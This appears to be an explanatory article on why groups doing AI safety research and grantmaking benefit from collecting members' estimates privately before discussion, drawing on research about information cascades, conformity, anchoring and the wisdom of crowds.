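# Eliciting independent judgments before group discussion in AI safety research and grantmaking

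## How discussion makes judgments depend on one another

Eliciting independent judgments means collecting each group member's answer to a question before the members hear one another's. Economists, psychologists and forecasters have studied the practice for decades, and organizations that do or fund AI safety research use several versions of it. When a group discusses a question before answering it, later speakers tend to follow earlier ones, so ten matching answers may provide little more information than one.

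People working in AI safety often treat their colleagues' opinions as evidence, because feedback comes late, if at all, on questions such as whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe or whether a line of research will succeed. An outsider who hears that ten researchers agree would want to know whether all ten looked into the question themselves, or one did and the other nine took her word for it.

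Five procedures are meant to protect what each group member separately knows: blind first estimates, written down before anyone speaks; Delphi surveys, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds; anonymous polls; pre-registered credences, which are degrees of belief stated as probabilities and dated before a discussion or a result; and assigned critics, who must argue against the group. Judging any of these procedures requires understanding the different ways discussion makes judgments depend on one another.

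### The cascade model

People can end up copying one another even when none of them is lazy, timid or confused. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) present independently developed models in which everyone reasons correctly but the group still fails to use most of its information. This happens through an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices, so later choices add no information.

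Suppose an urn is equally likely to be a white urn, with two white balls for every black one, or a black urn, with two black balls for every white one. People take turns drawing a ball, looking at it in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they think it is. Each person's private signal is the colour of her ball, which matches the urn two times in three. She hears all the earlier announcements but doesn't see the earlier balls, and when the evidence balances exactly she goes with her own ball.

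The first person announces the color she drew. The second does the same, because even if his ball differs from hers, the evidence is balanced and he goes with his own. The first two announcements therefore reveal the first two balls. Suppose both were white and the third person draws black. The probability of those three draws is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27, from a white urn and 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/27, from a black urn. White is twice as likely, so she says "white". She would also have said "white" if she had drawn a white ball, so the fourth person learns nothing from her announcement. He is in the same position she was and says "white" whatever he draws, as does everyone after him.

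How often does the queue lock on to the wrong urn? Take people two at a time. The first two are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. A split cancels out and the next pair starts afresh. Sooner or later some pair agrees, and when it does it is four times as likely to be right as wrong. A long sequence therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five. It also settles fast: the chance that ten people pass without a cascade is under 2%. (Bikhchandani and his co-authors have people toss a coin when the evidence balances, which muddies the second announcement and raises the error to two in seven.)

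When nine people write down their guesses without hearing anyone else's, the majority is wrong about 14.5% of the time. With 25 blind votes, the error rate falls to about 4%, while in the open sequence it stays at one in five however many people take part. In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) simulated 400,000 rounds of the urn game and recorded how often the person at each place in the queue guessed right. The table compares some of their results with the accuracy of a blind majority, calculated from the binomial formula. Its third column shows what happens if the third person alone always announces her own ball.

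| People so far | Latest person, open sequence (Rich and Liu) | Latest person, if the third reports her own ball (Rich and Liu) | Majority of that many blind votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 74% | 67% | 74% |
| 5 | 77% | 79% | 79% |
| 7 | 79% | 81% | 83% |
| 9 | 79% | 82% | 86% |

With three people, guessing openly in sequence is as accurate as voting blind. In larger groups blind voting is more accurate, and five blind votes are about as accurate as an open sequence of any length. The third column shows why people in an open sequence don't share what they know. The third person loses seven percentage points of accuracy if she reports her own ball, while the people in places five to ten gain two or three points each, fourteen in all. The group would benefit from her report, but she has no selfish reason to make it.

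Banerjee calls this cost to others the herd externality, and his own example is harsher than the urns. A hundred people choose between two restaurants, with prior odds of 51% to 49% that A is better. Ninety-nine of them have private information that B is better, but the one person whose information favours A chooses first and goes there. The second person's information cancels the first's, so she follows the prior odds and chooses A, and all hundred eat at the worse restaurant. Banerjee notes that before people know when they will choose, they might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice, which bears directly on how to run a meeting. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly advise withholding the first medical opinion from the doctor who gives the second.

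In their model, if the best-informed person chooses first, everyone after her may simply follow, so a committee would do better to hear its members in reverse order of expertise (though they admit it is hard to see how such an order would arise by itself). Cascades are also fragile. In the urn game, a cascade of a thousand people still rests on a surplus of two balls, so showing everyone one more ball of the other colour is enough to make the next person consider her own draw again. Cascades form because people hear verdicts without the evidence behind them. If each person showed her ball as well as her guess, the evidence would keep accumulating and people would eventually stop repeating a wrong guess.

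How widely the model applies depends on the kind of answer people give. A choice between two urns, or between funding and rejecting a grant, reveals less of what someone knows than a probability does. If the third person in the example had announced her credence in the white urn, she would have said 67% after drawing a black ball and 89% after drawing a white one, so the fourth person could have worked out which ball she drew. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 proof by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right action when people can choose from a continuum of actions. Groups that exchange probabilities are therefore at less risk of a cascade in the strict sense than groups that exchange votes. They can still go wrong, because the proof assumes that listeners can work out exactly how much of a stated probability comes from the speaker's own evidence.

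### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the urn game experimentally. Participants drew from an urn they could not identify, announced their predictions one after another, and earned money for naming the right urn. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the draws made one possible, and some were cascades on the wrong urn. But participants copied others less readily than the theory predicts. Rich and Liu report that when a participant's own ball pointed one way and the evidence as a whole pointed the other, 26% of guesses followed the ball. By comparison, 4% of guesses fitted neither the ball nor the overall evidence.

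Later experiments repeat the pattern. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled data from 13 of them and found that the average player contradicts her own signal only when the odds against it exceed 2 to 1. A player with correct expectations would do so at any odds above even. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, disputed how he estimated the value of each choice. The published version of their comment confirmed the deviation but made it significantly smaller. The third person in the urn game faces odds of exactly 2 to 1 if the first two announced their balls faithfully. In the model, she copies them, but Weizsäcker's average player would be indifferent at those odds.

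Experience seems to make people more likely to trust their own signal rather than join a cascade. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, ran the game with professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade and with students. When players could either start a cascade or follow their own signal, the traders followed their own signal 51% of the time and the students 39%. The two groups earned about the same, and the traders fell into fewer wrong cascades.

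People may stick to their own signals because they overrate their own information, or because some of them want to help those who come next. March and Ziegelmeyer (2016), in *Altruistic Observational Learning*, designed an experiment to tell these explanations apart. They ran two queues with the same urn and signals of the same quality, but later participants could see the guesses from only one queue. An error of reasoning should have shown up equally in both. People whose guesses would be seen stuck to their own signals significantly more often when the monetary gain from following others was moderately small, but the difference disappeared when the gain was large. This is encouraging for anyone who runs a group, because it shows that people will sometimes give up a little accuracy to pass on what they know if they understand that others will build on it.

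Cascades also occur outside the laboratory. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review of the field, cites a study by Zhang of patients waiting for transplants, who refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused them. Laboratory experiments leave out most of what discourages people from disagreeing at work. Participants know that everyone's signal is equally good, that nobody is anyone's boss, and that only accuracy is rewarded. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the standard game and added a version that rewarded people for matching the others instead of for being right. By Rich and Liu's summary, cascades occurred about 78% of the time under the standard rules and about 97% of the time when people were rewarded for matching.

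### Conformity and anchoring

The runs of agreement in that second version come from conformity, which here means hiding a view to fit in, rather than from a cascade like the one in the urn game. Someone who conforms still holds her original view, while someone in a cascade has changed her mind about which answer is more likely to be right and would give the same answer in private.

Giving in to social pressure and learning from other people's judgments can look the same from outside. In experiments that Solomon Asch described in 1952, people compared the lengths of lines in a group, and some went along with answers that were plainly wrong. People usually attribute this to social pressure. Bikhchandani and colleagues, following Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 work, point out that it can also be explained as inference, since someone who hears everyone else call a line longer may take that as evidence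 that it is. Deutsch and Gerard also found that people rely more on others' judgments when they are less sure of their own, which is a concern for questions where everyone is unsure.

A secret ballot after an open discussion counteracts conformity because it reveals views that people had hidden. It doesn't counteract a cascade, since everyone will vote in secret for what they said aloud. Social sanctions also make a consensus produced by conformity harder to break as it grows, whereas a cascade stays as easy to break as when it began, and one good piece of public evidence may undo it.

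A third mechanism is anchoring, in which a person's estimate shifts toward a number they have already heard. It requires neither inference nor pressure. Suppose a grant reviewer who would have scored a proposal at 4 out of 10 hears a colleague say 8 and writes 6. This is ordinary learning if she raised her score because she trusts the colleague's judgment, but anchoring if she raised it only because her thinking started at 8. She may not be able to tell which happened. Anchoring can occur even when everyone knows the number is arbitrary. A secret ballot after the discussion doesn't prevent it either, because the reviewers have already heard the number.

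All three mechanisms operate only when someone hears another person's answer before giving their own. Recording everyone's answers before discussion therefore blocks all three, whichever does the most harm in a given group. This is the simplest argument for blind first estimates. They don't remove the influence of what people absorbed before the exercise began.

### Two senses of independence

"Independent" has two meanings in this field, and people often switch between them when making claims about groups. Judgments have procedural independence if no participant knew another's answer when giving their own. They have source independence if the participants' answers rest on different evidence, reading and assumptions.

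Two researchers might read the same influential essay on how soon AI systems will automate research, then write down their own estimates without seeing each other's. Their answers are procedurally independent. But if the essay contains a mistaken growth rate and both researchers build on it, they will err in the same direction, and the closeness of their estimates will look like confirmation even though both rest on the same source. Collecting the estimates separately, however carefully, can't remove this dependence, because it arose when the researchers read the essay.

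Discussion can also make judgments depend on one another when they draw on different evidence. For example, one researcher may have studied hardware costs and another the record of past forecasts. If they state their estimates aloud in turn, the second estimate may shift towards the first, and the group loses some of the information in the second researcher's evidence. Collecting both estimates before either researcher heard the other's would have preserved that information.

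The cascade model belongs with this second case. It assumes that people's signals are independent given the true state, so the whole loss comes from the order of speaking, and blind voting recovers it. In a small research community, whose members have read the same dozen documents and learned from the same few people, the signals are not independent even before anyone speaks. The 14.5% figure for nine blind votes is therefore too optimistic, and the more the nine voters have in common, the larger the error.

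### What shared error does to an average

For numerical estimates that amount has an exact form. Let each of n people give an estimate whose error has variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The average of the n estimates then has variance

s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

The formula is easiest to understand if we split each person's error into a shared part, with variance rs², and an individual part, with variance (1 − r)s². When we average n estimates, the individual parts partly cancel, so the variance they contribute is divided by n. The shared part is the same in every estimate, so averaging does not reduce it.

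If sixteen people's errors each have variance s² and are uncorrelated (r = 0), the variance of their average is s²/16, or 0.0625s², and the typical error is a quarter of one person's. If the correlation between any two people's errors is r = 0.3, the variance is s²(0.3 + 0.7/16), or about 0.344s², and the typical error is 59% of one person's. The average of sixteen such estimates is about as accurate as the average of three independent ones. Adding more people hardly helps, because the variance never drops below 0.3s², which is equivalent to about 3.3 independent estimates.

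An organizer also can't detect the shared error from the group's numbers alone. The sixteen numbers differ only because of personal errors, so a margin of error calculated from their spread in the usual way would be about 0.21s, when the true figure is 0.59s. Close agreement among people with common sources should therefore reassure the organizer much less than it naturally does.

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and nobody can measure r on a question whose answer is still unknown. But an organizer can still use the formula to decide where to focus. Discussion before the estimates and shared reading both raise r. A blind procedure removes the effect of discussion. The only way to reduce the effect of shared reading is to find people who know different things, so the sixteenth colleague from the same office adds much less than the first outsider.

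### Independent impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

People eventually hear their colleagues' views, and it would be foolish to pretend they haven't. A distinction from the blogs of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, two overlapping groups from which much of the AI safety field grew, helps them keep track of who contributed what as they talk. An independent impression is what a person would believe if she gave no weight to the fact that others believe something. It can still draw on their arguments, as far as she has understood and assessed them. Her all-things-considered belief is what she believes after also giving weight to their views.

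The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Independent impression* traces the idea to April 2008, when Rolf Nelson, a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias, complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they had factored in everyone else's. Hal Finney then wrote a post asking for suggestions. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "independent impression" and Robin Hanson offered "independent belief" and "first impression", but no clear favorite emerged. A year later, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk recommended that people keep their "individual impressions", based only on evidence they had verified themselves, explicitly separate from their "beliefs". The idea then received little attention until 2017, when Katja Grace wrote several posts applying it and Gregory Lewis drew the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

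*Share Impressions Before Credences* (Gertler, 2018) illustrates the problem with two equally good weather forecasters, Aaron and Max. Aaron says there is a 60% chance of rain. Max had thought 80%, but he averages the two figures and reports 70%. Aaron then averages his 60% with Max's 70% and gets 65%. If Max had reported his original 80%, Aaron would also have reached 70%, the figure on which two equally good forecasters should agree. Max was honest, but half the weight in his number came from Aaron's estimate, so Aaron was partly updating on his own opinion. This problem remains when people exchange probabilities instead of votes, and each further speaker makes it harder to separate the original estimates.

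The norm that grew out of such cases is to state independent impressions in discussion, act on all-things-considered beliefs, and say which of the two one is giving. This neatly solves the problem in the urn game, where the third person had to use one announcement both to inform the others and to place her own bet, and the two purposes conflicted. If she can say "my ball was black, but I'm betting on white", the others get her evidence and she keeps her seven percentage points.

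Some people disagree with the second half of the norm and argue that impressions should also guide choices of research topic and career. This has some merit, because if everyone acts on the same blended consensus, an idea that a tenth of the field finds promising may get no work at all. The argument is weaker for a single decision that a group makes together, such as whether to fund a project, because there is no portfolio to diversify.

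The first half also has problems. Hanson objected early on that there is no clear line between the two kinds of belief, only degrees of indirection. A fact that someone looked up in an encyclopedia could count as her own impression or as deference to the encyclopedia. The two researchers with their essay raise the same problem. Each could sincerely report an independent impression that came almost entirely from a third person's argument, so the label doesn't guarantee that their sources are independent. A commenter on Gertler's post remarked that most people agree with the principle but few practise it. Part of the reason may be that earlier judgments are hard to remember. After an hour's conversation, Max has to recall that he came in at 80%, and by then 70% may feel like what he thought all along.

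## Writing down estimates before anyone speaks

A group of eight can collect blind first estimates with a form, ten minutes and one person to gather the answers. Silver and colleagues (2021) write that, across many subjects, the simple average of independent answers is often more accurate than most of the people who gave them, and occasionally more accurate than the best experts. They add that independence frequently breaks down in practice, and most of the care in running the procedure goes into preventing that.

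### Running the exercise

The organizer first defines the question and its units. If the question is "How soon will AI automate research?", one person may think of the first automated experiment and another of the replacement of the last human scientist, so their answers may differ by twenty years even if they agree. "In what year will AI systems first do half of the research tasks our staff did in 2025?" is clumsier, but the organizer can average the answers.

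The wording of a question can also reveal the asker's own estimate. If a programme officer asks whether a project deserves the $200,000 she has pencilled in, everyone learns her number and their replies will drift towards it. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) examine this habit in *The Inclusion of Anchors When Seeking Advice*. The officer could instead ask "How much, if anything, should we give?" or have a colleague with no stake in the project write the question.

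Next, everyone gets the same material, so that estimates don't differ merely because people received different information. But shared reading also leads to shared errors, which the organizer can limit by circulating evidence (the proposal, the budget, the applicant's past results) and leaving out conclusions. If an investigator's memo ends "I'd put this at 70%", the readers' estimates are no longer independent of the investigator's. People who know something that isn't in the file should use it and note it beside their estimate.

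Each person then answers privately, by a deadline. The most common mistake is probably using a shared spreadsheet with one row per person. Whoever opens the file fifth sees four answers, even though the exercise feels independent because the answers are written. This recreates the queue in the urn game, with the order set by who checks their messages first. A form that hides earlier responses prevents this. So do separate messages to one collector, provided that she records her own estimate before reading the others. Anyone who misses the deadline and sees the results can no longer give a blind estimate, so the organizer should leave them out of the first average.

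A manager's view is harder to deal with once staff know it, because they may remember what the director said about a research agenda last month when they write their estimates. *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) found that teams did worse when their leaders felt powerful, because those leaders dominated the talking and the others communicated less openly. A director who wants to know what her staff think can avoid discussing the question beforehand, let someone else frame it, and read the answers without names attached. She should still submit her own estimate, since she may know more than anyone else.

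Finally, the organizer displays everyone's original written answers at the same time. This is safer than asking people to read their answers aloud in turn, because someone who wrote 20% and has just heard three colleagues say 70% may announce "somewhere around 50". Displaying every answer also shows disagreements that would be hidden if the group saw only the average. An average of 45% could come from eight people who all answered near 45%, or from two equal camps at 10% and 80%, and the group would want to discuss very different things in each case.

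When people's estimates are independent and unbiased, those whose estimates agree closely before discussion tend to be more accurate. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) shows this with simulations and analytical arguments. Collecting estimates blind helps keep them independent but does not reduce bias.

### Pairs who talked first

The most direct test of the practice comes from a study of pairs. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (Minson, Mueller and Larrick, 2018) examined pairs who had to agree on an estimate. Some pairs made separate estimates before they talked, and others began talking straight away. The benchmark was the average of the two people's independent judgments. The study also distinguished questions where guesses could range very widely from those where the answer had natural limits, as a percentage does.

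Pairs who skipped the separate estimates did much worse than the average on both types of question. Minson, Mueller and Larrick attribute this to the narrow range of answers these pairs considered. Suppose the true figure is 45 and two people, left alone, would have written 20 and 60. Their average is 40, which misses by only 5 because one estimate is too low and the other too high. But if the first person says "20" aloud before the second has settled on a number, and the second then says "maybe 30", they are likely to agree on about 25 and miss by 20, without either knowing that the second would have written 60 alone.

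When pairs estimated separately first, discussion did about as well as averaging on questions whose answers had natural limits. It did better than averaging when answers could range widely, because it helped people catch enormous errors. If one person confuses millions with billions, averaging leaves about half of the error, while a partner may spot it in seconds. Many AI safety questions are open-ended in this way, such as the cost of training a future system or the number of people working on a problem.

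An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers gives an idea of the size of the loss. In *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012), Minson and Mueller had some participants estimate quantities alone and others in pairs, with no separate estimates first. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that participants were offered a $30 bonus in each of two rounds, minus $1 for every percentage point of error. Minson and Mueller (2013) later compared the pairs' joint estimates with averages of the estimates of two people who had worked separately. The pairs missed by 40.4 percentage points on average and the averages by 34.4. Talking first therefore raised the error by about 17%, even though both methods drew on two people's knowledge. The pairs still did slightly better than single individuals, so the conversation helped, but less than averaging separate estimates would have.

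That comparison came from a dispute over how much weight a joint estimate deserves. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt had argued that a pair's estimate contains two opinions, so a pair should give one outsider's estimate only a third of the weight. Minson and Mueller calculated the weights that would have led to the right answers. The pairs should have given the outsider 52.9%, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By this measure, an estimate two people had agreed on through discussion deserved about as much weight as one from a person who had talked to nobody. A grant committee could apply the same reasoning to three members who agreed on a view before the meeting.

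The exact figures may not carry over to other groups. They come from one experiment designed to answer a different question, and Schultze and colleagues (2019) note that groups in other studies have ranged from no better than a single member to better than the average of their members. All these experiments used questions with known answers. But the 2018 result is harder to dismiss, because the researchers set out to compare the two ways of working and found that talking first gave worse results on both types of question.

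### Polls in sequence and all at once

In an open poll of more than two people, the order of voting can also matter. In mock-jury experiments published in 1988, James H. Davis and colleagues varied the order in which jurors declared their verdicts in a straw poll. A run of similar early votes could sway the jurors who declared later. A simultaneous poll prevents this because nobody hears the others' votes before declaring their own.

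Research suggests that listeners are poor at correcting for speaking order themselves, for example by treating the fifth "yes" as weaker evidence than the first. *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, by Richardson, Davis and Keil, reviews studies based on the urn game in which observers watched several informants name the same urn. (This is Isaac Davis, not the Davis of the mock juries.) In work by Xie and Hayes, some observers saw informants who had heard one another, and others saw informants who had answered in private. Both groups trusted a unanimous verdict equally. When the experimenters showed observers both arrangements and asked which was more informative, between 35% and 40% chose each one, and the rest thought it made no difference.

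People are more likely to suspect that public agreement is insincere when there is a social reason for it. Richardson and colleagues told participants about an imaginary five-person team choosing between two model airplanes. Four members privately preferred the blue design and one preferred the yellow, and the one who preferred yellow spoke first. When the experimenters described him as very popular, 88 of 118 participants expected at least one of the other four to switch to yellow in public, and 52 expected all four to switch. When they said nothing about his popularity, 46 of 120 expected at least one to switch, and 19 expected all four to. In both versions, about three-quarters of participants thought all four would still privately prefer blue.

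A second experiment hid the private opinions and showed participants only the votes, all five of which were for yellow. On a 20-point scale, they leaned 3.7 points towards yellow when the first speaker was not especially popular and 2.4 points when he was. They allowed for the popular speaker's influence by discounting the vote by about a third, but that discount would be much too small if he had turned a four-to-one majority for blue into a unanimous vote for yellow.

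These results also bear on the common remedy of letting junior people speak first. Richardson and colleagues' third experiment put the dissenter last. Almost everyone expected him to keep his private preference for yellow, but about half of the participants who heard he was popular, and about 70% of those who didn't, expected him to vote blue. Speaking last would keep him from influencing the others, but the group would lose his opinion. Revealing everyone's estimates at once avoids both problems. However, these are online participants' guesses about a fictional team, and real meetings may go differently.

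### Does writing an answer down entrench it?

The main objection to blind first estimates is that people defend what they have written, even when they might otherwise have listened with an open mind. If so, the procedure would preserve the information each member brings but stop the group from using it in the discussion.

The classic evidence comes from Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 experiments, in which students judged the lengths of lines while learning that others had unanimously given wrong answers. Some students wrote nothing down beforehand. Others first wrote their own judgment on a Magic Pad (an erasable toy slate), on paper they would throw away, or on paper they would sign and hand in. Students who had written nothing conformed most often. Writing on the slate reduced conformity somewhat, and writing on paper reduced it much more, whether or not students expected anyone else to see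 the paper.

Writing down an estimate therefore commits people to it, even when nobody else sees it. In this experiment, that commitment also made people more accurate, because the others gave wrong answers by design. In a real meeting, nobody knows in advance whether the majority is wrong, so the same commitment could just as easily preserve an error.

In experiments on advice-taking, a person typically makes an estimate, sees someone else's and then may revise their own. People usually revise too little. Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011) found across four studies that members of pairs gave their partner's estimate too little weight. Liberman and colleagues (2011) examined one cause, using questions about social and political issues. People tend to attribute disagreement to the other person's bias, and do so more the further apart the two views are. Yet a wide gap is often the most useful,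 since it may mean that the other person has drawn on different information. An AI safety team that brings in an outsider for source independence should therefore expect its members to discount that person's views.

Everyone in these experiments estimated before seeing advice, so the experiments can't show whether estimating first is the cause. That requires a comparison with people who see the advice before forming a view, and two such comparisons had different results. In three studies published in 2012, Ilan Yaniv and Shoham Choshen-Hillel asked participants to estimate the calories in foods using other people's estimates. Some participants knew which food they were judging and could form their own opinion first. Others were "blindfolded" and saw only the other people's numbers. The blindfolded participants were more accurate because they weighed the numbers evenly, while the others favoured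 numbers near their own.

*Pushing Away from Representative Advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared people who made an independent estimate and then revised it after seeing advice with people who saw the advice before making any estimate. Across five studies, those who saw the advice first were less likely to end up close to it. They tended to start from the advice and adjust away from it, while many of those who had already made an estimate were willing to adopt the advice.

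The second comparison is closer to an ordinary meeting. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's blindfolded participants had no opinion to defend because they didn't know what they were judging. A researcher who has read a proposal has an opinion to defend whether or not she writes it down. If she doesn't, there is just no record of where she started. The blindfold result is a good argument for having an outsider combine the estimates, but it gives little support to the idea that colleagues would listen better if they didn't write down their estimates first.

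Talking first doesn't prevent entrenchment either. When Minson and Mueller's pairs saw someone else's estimate, they gave it less weight than individuals did. According to the abstract in Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, the pairs' greater confidence fully accounted for the difference. Medical Xpress reports that the pairs' small lead in accuracy vanished after the revision round, and that they would have done significantly better if they had yielded to outside input. Schultze and colleagues later found the same reluctance in new experiments, though they dispute that it reflects a special closed-mindedness in groups. Either way, a group that begins by talking commits to one shared number, and nobody in the room has started from a different one.

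Entrenchment also does less harm to a group's average than to its members' own answers. If the pair who wrote 20 and 60 each move only 30% of the way towards the other, to 32 and 48, their average is still 40. It stays at 40 whenever both are equally stubborn, however stubborn they are. But if the person at 20 refuses to move and the other drops from 60 to 40, the average falls to 30, and the more stubborn person has gained influence without any new evidence. An organizer who has kept the blind estimates can see that this happened and ask what changed the second person's mind. Without them, she would see only that the gap had narrowed.

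### Private or public

The evidence favours collecting first estimates privately, mainly because when people give estimates publicly one at a time, only the first person answers without knowing anyone else's. Revealing estimates simultaneously, for instance by holding up cards, protects independence just as well as using a form. Groups can decide separately whether to show names beside the estimates.

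The evidence on whether people should sign their estimates is thinner. Deutsch and Gerard's students resisted group pressure about equally whether they planned to throw away their written answers or hand them in. Leaving names off may therefore do little to make people more willing to change their estimates, though people often assume it does. Anonymity is more likely to help by letting someone disagree with the director, since a person who knows that her name will appear can shade her number towards the director's even if she answers alone. The drawback is that colleagues can't tell which estimate came from the person who knows most about the subject. Names may be reasonable for a team of equals making a forecast, but probably not when a team is assessing its own manager's project.

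### The recommendation in *Noise*

Many managers know the practice from *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. They use "noise" to mean unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, and they recommend reducing it through habits they call decision hygiene. One habit is to collect independent judgments from several people before the group confers, and then consider averaging them. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman had already advised committees to have every member write a brief summary of their position before discussing an issue.

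The recommendation rests partly on the arithmetic of averaging and partly on evidence that people who should agree often disagree without knowing it. When underwriters at an insurance company priced the same cases separately, two of them typically differed by 55%, while executives had expected about 10%. A committee that discusses each case before anyone writes down a number would never discover such a gap, so blind estimates are useful even to a group that plans to ignore the average.

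The third support is research on social influence. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein give much weight to an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in which visitors to a website chose songs by unknown bands. The experimenters split the visitors into separate "worlds" and showed them how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different worlds, largely because of who happened to choose first. This shows convincingly that visible early choices can influence later ones. But taste in music has no correct answer, and the experiment did not involve writing down estimates before a meeting.

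The experiments with pairs are better evidence that written estimates improve a group's accuracy than most of what made the book's advice famous. They also fit the fuller version of that advice, which involves more than averaging people's first numbers. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend a sequence called estimate-talk-estimate, in which people write down a number, explain it to one another and then each write down a new one.

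## When discussion after first estimates improves accuracy

After collecting blind estimates, the organizer can average them right away or let people discuss them and then collect a second set. Averaging right away saves an hour and keeps the estimates independent, but reviewers don't learn what the others know. Suppose one of eight reviewers has heard that an applicant's key engineer resigned last week. Her low score lowers the average by only an eighth of what the news warrants, whereas all eight reviewers could adjust their scores if she told the group.

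Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether discussion after first estimates improves accuracy. The experiments differed in whose accuracy the researchers measured, who had the most influence, and whether people exchanged reasons or only numbers.

### Seeing other people's numbers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known evidence for stopping after first estimates. The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, with each student alone in a cubicle, and asked six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Students answered each question five times and were paid for accuracy each time. After each round, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, all twelve estimates for another two, and nothing about the others' answers for the remaining two.

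When students saw other people's estimates, the spread of answers shrank sharply, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the range of answers, so an outsider would have had to include roughly one more person's answer at each end to be sure of capturing it. The students' confidence in their answers rose more than it did on questions where they saw no one else's estimates.

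A small example shows who loses from this. Three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 50. They write 30, 60 and 90, look at one another's numbers, and change their answers to 50, 60 and 70. Their average is 60 both times. For any set of estimates,

(error of the average)² = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates.

In this example, the squared error of the group's average is 100 both before the exchange (700 − 600) and after it (167 − 67, rounded). The exchange doesn't help someone who wants a single number from the group, and it misleads someone who reads the range of estimates as a margin of error, because the truth now lies at the edge of that range. But the three people's own estimates are more accurate on average, with their average squared error falling by three-quarters.

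The students in Zurich must have gained in the same way, because individual error has to fall whenever the spread falls and the error of the average doesn't rise. Part of the extra confidence that Lorenz and his co-authors treat as a trap was justified, because they asked students how sure they were of their own estimates, and those estimates had improved on average.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, responded to Lorenz with an experiment that allowed discussion. Students at the University of Pennsylvania answered 16 questions alone, discussed each one for 90 seconds in online chat groups of 8 to 10, and answered again. Their individual estimates improved significantly on 12 of the 16 questions, while those of students who answered twice without a chat improved on none.

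The discussions improved individuals' estimates much more clearly than they improved the group's average. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) reanalyzed the same data and found that the average moved closer to the truth in 55% of the discussions, which could easily be chance. A team whose members will each act on their own beliefs therefore has good reason to talk, but a committee that needs one number has to look more carefully at how discussion affects the average.

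### Who moves the average

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, argued that the effect of social influence on accuracy depends on the shape of the network. Their participants shared numerical estimates without giving reasons. In some groups, each person saw the estimates of the same number of others. In other groups, everyone saw the estimate of one central person.

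The average improved in the groups where everyone was equally connected. More accurate people tended to change their answers less, so the average moved towards their estimates. The same stubbornness can distort a group's average when the stubborn members know less. In the groups with one person at the centre, the average moved towards that person's estimate, which could make it more or less accurate.

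Open discussion resembles the second arrangement even when everyone is free to speak, because some people talk more or argue better. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, describe the result with a simple formula:

final average = ω × (the dominant person's first estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the average of all first estimates).

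The weight ω is 0 if everyone has equal influence and 1 if the group adopts one person's answer. Suppose ω is 0.2 and five people write 10, 20, 30, 40 and 150, which average 50. If the truth is 35, any of the four lowest guessers would improve the average by dominating the discussion. The person who wrote 20, for example, would pull it down to 44. If the truth is 70, only the person who wrote 150 would improve the average, and any of the other four would make it worse.

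If talkative people are no more accurate than quiet ones, the chance that discussion helps is therefore roughly the share of members whose first estimates lie on the same side of the average as the truth. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát tested this prediction in a preregistered experiment with 4,000 people recruited online and placed in groups of 20. Between their first and last estimates, 100 groups chatted for three minutes, while members of the other 100 spent the same time looking at their groupmates' estimates and revising their own.

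Chatting made the average estimate more accurate in 54% of groups, and exchanging numbers did so in 45%. Neither figure differs reliably from 50%. But chatting improved the average 69% of the time when most members' first estimates were on the same side of the average as the true answer, and only 40% of the time when most were on the other side. Groups were also more likely to improve if their most talkative member's first estimate was on the same side as the true answer, though talkativeness had almost no relation to accuracy.

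The improvement found in 2017 from exchanging numbers did not reappear overall. Groups still improved when their accurate members were also the stubborn ones, but accurate members were not reliably more stubborn. In the direct comparison, the difference between chatting and exchanging numbers was in the predicted direction but not statistically clear. The groups were also anonymous strangers. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát suspect that status would make the effect stronger in a real organization, which seems likely because the most talkative person is often the director.

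An organizer can't tell which side of the average the truth lies on without already knowing the truth, so Almaatouq and his co-authors looked for a clue that could be used in advance. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that groups did better with concentrated influence when a few very high guesses stretched out the first estimates, but better with similar influence for everyone when the estimates were spread more evenly around the middle. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, a 2012 modelling paper, had already concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether influence helps or harms in general, because that depends on the crowd's starting diversity and accuracy.

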